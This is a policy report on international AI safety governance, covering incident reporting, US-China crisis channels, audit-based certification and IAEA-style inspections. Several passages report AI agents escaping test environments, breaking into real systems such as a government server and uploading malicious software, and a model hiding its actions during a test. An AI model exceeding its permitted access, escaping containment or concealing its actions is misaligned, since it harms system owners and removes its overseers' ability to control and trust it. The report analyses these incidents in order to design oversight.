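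Australia's proposed standards would require AI developers to report incidents quickly, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and a new regulator could impose fines, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But the AI review only asked officials to consider mandatory reporting and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The reporting requirement would protect only Australia unless other countries adopt it or agree to share what they learn.

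### Could reports help attackers?

Like a detailed evaluation result, an incident report may help an attacker. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password. Sending such details to many governments increases the risk, because some of them use unrepaired flaws to spy. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. In 2022, Microsoft argued that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers.

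Keeping a flaw secret, however, protects a system only if attackers cannot find it themselves. The Medicare agent found a flaw without anyone asking it to hack, so a criminal with a similar agent might have found it too during the 29 days when OpenAI knew and Services Australia did not. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours. That speed is a reason both to warn the owner of a vulnerable system at once and to keep the details from everyone else until the owner has repaired it.

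A reporting rule can warn other governments and still keep the details of an unrepaired flaw private by giving recipients different information. The owner of the affected system would get the technical details immediately, while other governments would get a short alert about the kind of attack and how to protect themselves. The public could get a full account after the repair. Security researchers already do much the same with software companies, often giving them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

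Weaknesses in the models are harder to handle. An engineer may be able to repair a server in days, but there may be no known way to stop a model from getting around restrictions, and other companies' models may behave the same way. If publication had to wait for a repair, a developer could keep the problem secret for years. The rule would need to set a deadline for the developer to describe the behaviour, though the developer could leave out the prompts and methods that would let someone reproduce it.

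## Direct channels between rival powers

Australia, an American ally, treated the Medicare breach as a failure by a company. In Australia's place, China might have suspected a deliberate American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

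Two kinds of arrangement can help:

- A crisis channel is a direct line between two rival governments for urgent messages, especially about events that one could mistake for an attack by the other.
- A safety exchange is a continuing exchange of methods for preventing accidents, such as ways to lock a nuclear weapon or test an AI model.

A crisis channel links only two adversaries, so it can carry messages that neither would send to a wider group. The two need to agree only on how to reach each other, whereas incident reporting usually involves many countries that follow a common rule about what to report and when.

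### How Washington and Moscow stayed in touch

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of the Soviet leader's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct hotline. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock so they would notice any fault before a crisis.

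The leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement went further than a crisis channel by setting rules of conduct. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not stage mock attacks on passing ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review recent incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Some confrontations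 still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union also each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock. The centers handle routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests, while leaders use the hotline to communicate with each other. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration did so in October 2016, when it warned Russia not to interfere in the American election. The message got through but did not settle the dispute, since Russia denied interfering.

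### The channels that China suspended

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by halting calls between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, who declined.

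At a summit in November 2023, the United States and China pledged to restore all three channels, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024 after a 20-month gap and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2026, the two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington and safety at sea in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

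American officials tend to see these channels as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated them as a benefit of good relations. Chinese officials have also objected that safer encounters make it easier for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China, comparing the channels to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. That objection has some force, but it applies less well to AI, since a telephone line to the other government would be unlikely to make either one want its AI agents to escape control.

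### Sharing safety technology with a rival

In 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals in some cases but not others. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes these as cases where the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China. Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Sharing complex technology requires experts from both sides to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information.

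Describing a safety technology to a rival can be easier than helping the rival install it. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the general idea, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, and they could do so without revealing much about American weapons. Building such a lock into another country's warhead is much harder, because the engineers may need to know how the warhead works. When China sought help with these locks in the 1990s, the United States did not provide it.

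Trust also affected simpler forms of help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material with better locks, cameras and records. American and Chinese laboratories began similar work in the mid-1990s, but it ended after the United States accused China of stealing weapon designs.

Ding applied the finding to AI, including a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". By the same reasoning, the United States would give away little if it told China that a model had hidden its actions during a test. Helping a Chinese laboratory install an American system for catching such behaviour would be riskier, because the laboratory's engineers might learn how the American model works or how to evade the system.

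### The AI talks from 2023 to September 2026

The AI talks between Washington and Beijing began before Trump returned to office, but they had a long gap:

- November 2023: Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).
- 14 May 2024: officials held the first session in Geneva, which both sides called constructive, as Xu and Yang (2024) reported.
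- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a new dialogue, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
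- September 2026: officials held talks on AI around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

The two sides wanted different things from the Geneva session. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China's approach as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations. The American team, under the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks more as a specialised way to manage risk. In 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators took over most of the coordination, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. These negotiators already met often, but they were now handling AI safety while also arguing about tariffs and chips.

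Each government published its own account of what the presidents agreed in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant parts of both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status of the talks** | The countries "established" them | The countries agreed on their establishment |
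| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | Agreement to establish a communication channel | Agreement to establish a communication channel |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

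The presidents had agreed to create a channel but had not yet published a design for it. Neither government's text specified what would count as an incident, who would answer or how quickly, and these omissions matter more than the difference in names. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

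### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also mentioned a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was describing American expectations in a speech, and China had not published these terms.

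In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

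Bessent announced a more specific result on television that day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would cover far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement. China's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

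By early December 2026, neither government had announced that the incident channel was open, named the offices at each end, or reported a test message. It was also unclear whether officials had held the separate AI Dialogue session planned for November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Can rivals cooperate on safety while they compete?

Many supporters of these talks argue that rival powers can cooperate on safety while they compete. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls for practical cooperation alongside the rivalry. For this to work, China and the United States need some shared dangers, information they can exchange without losing an advantage, some reason to believe each other, and a hotline that both will answer.

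Rival powers share some dangers, since misuse and runaway AI agents can both cross borders. One of the Chinese experts quoted by AI Safety in China warned that either side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrow measures, including joint exercises and communication channels for incidents. Washington and Moscow needed no more common ground than this to set up their hotline.

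Sharing information is harder, and the risk of leaks depends on what is shared. An alert about an escaped agent might contain only its likely targets and a way to recognise it. This could reveal what a secret model can do, but a government can leave out how the developer built it. Test methods reveal more, since a good test for hacking ability contains examples of successful attacks. Sharing a better way to control agents could also make a rival's military agents more useful.

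Trump has already set a limit on sharing. After the September summit, he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in this lead made it easier for him to approve talks. The lead may also make Washington less willing to share technology. The administration was keeping unreleased models even from British testers that month, so it is unlikely to give Chinese testers more than general methods.

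Even a detailed message is useless if the other side thinks it is a lie. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. For example, China might find an American agent in a power company's network, put the chance of a deliberate attack at 50%, and then receive a message from Washington saying it was an accident. If Washington would always send this message after an accident, and 40% of the time after an attack, the chance of an attack falls to about 29%. If Washington would send it equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 50%.

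Sending a false message would be riskier if it came with evidence that China could check. The developer's records might show what task the agent had, when it left its test environment and what it did next, but they might also reveal how the model works. The two governments could agree in advance on a short list of records to exchange after an incident, without giving either the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

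A government also cannot warn of an event it does not know about, and in the Australian case OpenAI was slow both to find the breach and to report it. The channel would work much better if each country required its developers to report such events to its government immediately.

The line could still go unanswered, as it did in 2023. The AI channel is especially vulnerable to trade disputes because trade negotiators handle most of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The presidents met anyway. But the trade truce expires in January 2027, and if the dispute worsens, the AI talks would be easy to suspend.

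Regular use could make the channel harder to abandon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could begin with daily test messages, as on the hotline, and a yearly review by technical staff, as under the Incidents at Sea agreement. Putting the channel in a permanently staffed office, separate from the trade teams, would also give it some protection from disputes over chips. These measures couldn't force a leader to answer, but officials who exchanged messages every day would notice immediately if the other side stopped.

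## Common standards enforced by audit and market access

A crisis channel can limit the harm from an AI accident, but it does not oblige either government to prevent one. To create that obligation, governments could agree on minimum standards and let an international body audit each state against them. The body cannot punish a country that fails its audit, so other states do so by restricting trade with it or keeping its companies out of their markets.

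An auditor examines a government's oversight and leaves the inspection of companies to the national regulator. In aviation, for example, the auditor checks whether a country has enough qualified inspectors and whether they act on what they find, while those inspectors check the airlines. Weapons inspection is more intrusive, because an international agency sends its own staff to a site to measure what is there. An AI auditor might read a regulator's files on ten recent releases without accessing any of the models, so a country that wants to protect its developers' secrets should find an audit easier to accept than an inspection.

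### Airline safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has run compulsory audits of states' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors look at eight elements of a state's system, including its aviation law, licensing and record of resolving safety problems. If a state cannot properly oversee its airlines or airports, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

National authorities give these findings force, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can restrict or bar that country's airlines. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. In mid-2025 the EU banned 169 airlines, 142 of them because their home authorities' oversight was inadequate, so even a well-run airline can lose access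 to Europe because of its regulator.

An ICAO audit in January 2015 found that Thai authorities had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In December, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

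It is harder to show how much audits have improved safety. Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But audits became compulsory only in 1999, so better aircraft and training must explain much of the improvement.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. They tell states to make both a crime, for example, and to require banks to identify their customers. FATF has about 40 members, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same rules. A review goes through these steps:

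1. Experts from other governments and international organisations grade a country's laws against each recommendation.
2. They visit the country and grade how well its system works in practice, on 11 outcomes.
3. A country with too many failing grades usually gets a year to improve.
4. If progress is too slow, FATF agrees an action plan with the country and puts it on the public "grey list".
5. FATF removes the country once it has completed the plan and reviewers have confirmed this on a visit.

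FATF puts the most serious cases on a separate blacklist. It has rarely called for countermeasures, and for years it did so only against Iran and North Korea.

The process can take years. In 2021, reviewers gave South Africa failing grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations. Parliament passed two laws in late 2022, but FATF also wanted evidence of enforcement. It added South Africa and Nigeria to the grey list in February 2023 (Politicsweb, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023*, 2023). South Africa completed a plan of 22 actions and left the list in October 2025, four years after the review.

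The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that grey-listing, which does not order banks to do anything, works through the market. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and those fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore want a simple measure of each country's risk, which the list provides. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher costs, and their banks press the government to change the law, as Morse explained in a talk on her later book.

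### Did listing change anything?

In September 2001, the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution requiring every state to criminalise terrorist financing. By 2009, only about 20 countries had strong laws against it, according to Morse. FATF began its current listing process in 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had such laws. Morse's 2019 study attributes a significant part of this increase to listing. The timing supports that conclusion, though FATF was also reviewing countries and explaining its rules throughout.

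The evidence that listing costs countries money is less consistent. Morse's analysis of bank data from 2010 to 2015 found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, mainly what a country's banks owe to banks abroad. Case-Ruchala and Nance called the wider evidence mixed at best in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021). They later repeated Morse's analysis and found that missing economic data had reduced its sample from 47 listed countries to ten. Dropping the economic controls let them include all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF had never listed, and the estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid.

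In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), which covers 2000 to 2019, found negative correlations mainly between 2008 and 2015 and some positive ones afterwards.

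These studies measure different flows over different years, so they do not contradict each other on every point. But they leave real doubt about whether listing reliably does economic harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest one reason it might not: banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, which tells them more than a country's place on FATF's list.

Governments may nevertheless change their laws because they expect to lose money, whether or not they would. An AI body could benefit from the same fear at first, but the threat could weaken for every country if a few ignored the list and lost nothing.

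### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization built on the aviation, shipping and financial models. It would certify states, which they call jurisdictions, and would cover only civilian AI. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the common standards in law and show that it could enforce them. One version of the standards would require the state to license three things:

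- Frontier models above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used.
- The companies that train such models, which would have to show that their security was good enough.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

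Certified states would refuse to import AI products, or other goods made with AI, if any part of the supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and AI models to such countries. World trade rules allow restrictions for safety and essential security, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that the proposed restrictions would meet these conditions.

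The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments ordinarily have to find the political will to punish each offender, and each would rather leave the job to others. Under this rule, they would have to decide jointly not to punish an offender. Trager and colleagues acknowledge, however, that if one major market left, others could follow.

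National regulators would deal with developers directly, so most technical secrets would stay within each country. The proposal also gives countries with advanced AI industries a larger role on the organisation's board, much as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

### A country that fails its audit

Suppose country C has one frontier developer, which earns $1 billion a year. C's law requires a full safety review before each release. The auditors find that the regulator has five employees and has approved all twelve of the developer's models based on the developer's own tests. They conclude that C's law meets the common standard but its enforcement does not.

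The international body gives C a year to hire testers and review the models again. Doing this properly would cost C and its developer $200 million a year, mostly through delayed releases. If C refuses, the certified countries are meant to stop buying from its developer. They account for 60% of its sales, so C would lose $600 million a year if they did. C is better off complying if it thinks the chance that they will close their markets is above one in three.

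Now suppose the certified countries account for only 15% of sales. C would then lose at most $150 million, and would do better to keep its weak regulator even if the penalty were certain. The certified countries could increase that loss by withholding chips, unless C made its own.

C might instead want to comply but have no one who can test a frontier model. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, it could ask the international organisation to monitor its developer, while C kept the power to punish violations. This would be cheaper and quicker than building a full regulator. Speed matters because C's developer could release several new models during the one-year grace period. An AI body would therefore need a way to suspend a certificate immediately when the danger was serious.

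### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter asking for part of this design. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported about 400 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By 19 October there were 499, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

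The scientists were responding to tests in which AI models had broken into outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. InfoCom described similar cases at other companies. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, after a testing partner's system stayed connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library for programmers, and the software reached 15 systems before it was removed.

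dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, use or test models capable of cyberattacks should start by keeping them off the internet, which engineers call air-gapping.
- Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access. It would also keep a record of containment failures, in which a model gets past the limits on what it can reach.
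- Organisations should have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the body's role to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) also reported that he thinks countries could share incident reports without adopting identical regulations. The three recommendations do not include audits of states or trade penalties. An earlier proposal by scientists, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, included both.

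Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. This is a weak objection to the letter, because containment standards would prevent such failures. The signatories called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

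Political support is a bigger problem. The Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. In September six large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. That month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with other G7 ministers about a technology stability board that would assess models, but Arab48 described this only as an idea under discussion.

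### Standards that auditors can check

Containment would be a good first standard because much of it is easy to check. An auditor can ask whether a regulator requires developers to disconnect their test systems, how often it verifies this and what it did after the last failure. The standard would also have prevented some of the year's incidents. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a containment failure too, so the problem is not limited to American companies.

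Rules for models that need the internet would be harder to write. A model that books travel or repairs software has to reach outside systems, so its developer cannot disconnect it. Until the AI safety institutes agree on more of their test methods, two honest auditors could disagree about whether a country's testing was good enough.

The audit body might also lack the information it needs to set standards. To choose a compute threshold, for instance, its staff would need to know how much computing power the latest methods require, which developers keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, but other governments might suspect that the real purpose was to help that state's companies.

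### Markets that would hurt

In aviation, the penalty is simple to apply because an aircraft has to land. AI crosses borders less visibly. The EU could stop a foreign company from selling access to a model, but customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had used that model to design a car part. A ban also would not reach open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Banning direct sales is therefore much more practical than banning every product made with uncertified AI.

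The penalty also hurts the countries that impose it. Passengers can usually switch to another airline, but most of the best AI models come from the United States. If Europe and Japan shut out American models, their own companies would lose some of the best tools. They could credibly threaten a smaller producer, but the United States would have good reason to doubt such a threat.

FATF has a similar problem with powerful members. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States a failing grade for letting companies hide their owners, but the country had too few failing grades overall to be listed. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule. Few banks could treat the United States as too risky to deal with. Market penalties would probably work best on middle-sized states that depend on foreign customers or chips,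 and worst on the two countries that build most frontier models.

### Poorer states on the list

Only three of the jurisdictions FATF has listed were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. This does not prove political bias, and Lawfare's review of Morse's book noted that at least 18 American allies had been on the grey list. But a poor country can fail a review because it lacks trained staff, and its people may then face more expensive transfers from relatives abroad. Federici's *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* found that assessors of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico treated such constraints as background instead of as causes of poor results.

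In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria to give priority to rich countries, countries with large financial sectors and its own members. The poorest countries now get up to two years to improve before FATF considers listing them. An AI body could go further and audit only states that have frontier developers or large data centres. Most countries have neither, so they could buy certified AI without having to set up a regulator.

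Help can work better than punishment when a state lacks skills. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff, and the country resolved its significant safety concern. An AI body would need a budget for similar help, because specialists in testing frontier models are scarce and expensive.

Governments can also misuse an outside standard at home. *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards* (Reimer, 2024) documents abuses of FATF's rules. In 2020, for example, Turkey cited those rules when it gave its government more power over charities. A government could use an AI licensing rule to shut down a company that hosted its critics, so auditors should look for excessive enforcement as well as weak enforcement.

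### Compliance on paper

By FATF's own count, the share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But a country can pass a law without changing what its banks do. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet researchers who posed as suspicious clients found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and that banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

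FATF grades practice separately from law for this reason, and South Africa's listing shows that new laws alone do not always satisfy FATF. An AI auditor could also assess practice by picking past releases at random and checking whether the regulator had repeated any of the developer's tests or ever delayed a model. It could also copy the researchers' method by trying to rent a large amount of computing power without a licence.

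A regulator with skilled staff and a good record can still miss a fatal flaw. American aviation oversight had scored well in ICAO's audits, but the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries largely accepted the American approval until the second crash, after which China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. AI regulators depend even more on developers for expertise and test results, so other governments would need an independent way to check the most dangerous models, even if the home regulator had done well in its audit.

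## Inspection agencies

When an audit is not enough, governments can send international inspectors to the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear material since the early 1960s, and most proposals for AI inspections start from its example.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The process has five steps:

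1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that handles it.
2. Operators divide each facility into accounting areas, record everything that enters or leaves, and regularly measure what is inside.
3. The state sends these accounts to the agency.
4. Inspectors check the records, count items and take their own measurements. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
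5. If the agency's head cannot resolve a discrepancy, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

The accounting rests on a simple sum:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and finds 507 kg at the end, leaving 3 kg unaccounted for. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as measurement error or material stuck inside pipes, so the IAEA compares it with the expected measurement error. If the standard error is 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable, but a gap of 8 kg would need an explanation. Accounting works less well in very large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% error has an uncertainty of 80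 kg, so the agency also needs cameras and seals.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection time is how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing. It should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, it is one year.

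The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors. It spends about €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, which is small by the standards of AI, where a single large data centre can cost billions. In 2025 the agency carried out almost 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 sites in 190 states, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

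Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha without finding any diversion of nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a secret weapons programme with thousands of employees, including factories for enriching uranium with giant magnets. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not visited. Iraq had also begun a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring.

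The inspectors had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. In 1997 the agency's board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. It requires states that accept it to declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA reported that such visits in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran.

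By the end of 2025, more than 25 years after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced its Additional Protocol, 138 states had the protocol in force alongside a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, so it could not rule out a hidden programme.

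Even the strongest inspection rights are useless if inspectors cannot get in. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the agency lost access to several sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by that November, but a year after the attacks they still could not inspect the damaged ones (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). That could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal was to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, but Iran had not told it where any of this uranium was.

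### Chemical weapons, and a treaty without inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Its inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which was completed in 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, where the owners worry about trade secrets. To protect these secrets, the convention allows "managed access" during the most intrusive visits. The host may cover sensitive equipment or shut down computers, but must then show its compliance another way.

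Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice. No government has ever done so. A challenge amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

The OPCW has also struggled to get a response to violations. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed that year.

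The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the 1990s governments negotiated an inspection protocol, but American drug companies lobbied against it because they feared for their trade secrets, as Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

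Biology is also much harder to inspect than nuclear energy. A state can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. An AI model that takes 100,000 chips to train poses an inspection problem more like that of uranium, but if a developer could train the same model on one rack of chips, the problem would be closer to that of biology.

### The argument for an "IAEA for AI"

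Public figures including Sam Altman of OpenAI have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI. The argument for copying its inspections has four premises:

1. Developing dangerous AI requires an input that is scarce and visible.
2. Inspectors can tell forbidden from permitted uses of that input without learning secrets.
3. They can do so before it is too late.
4. Governments will act on what the inspectors find.

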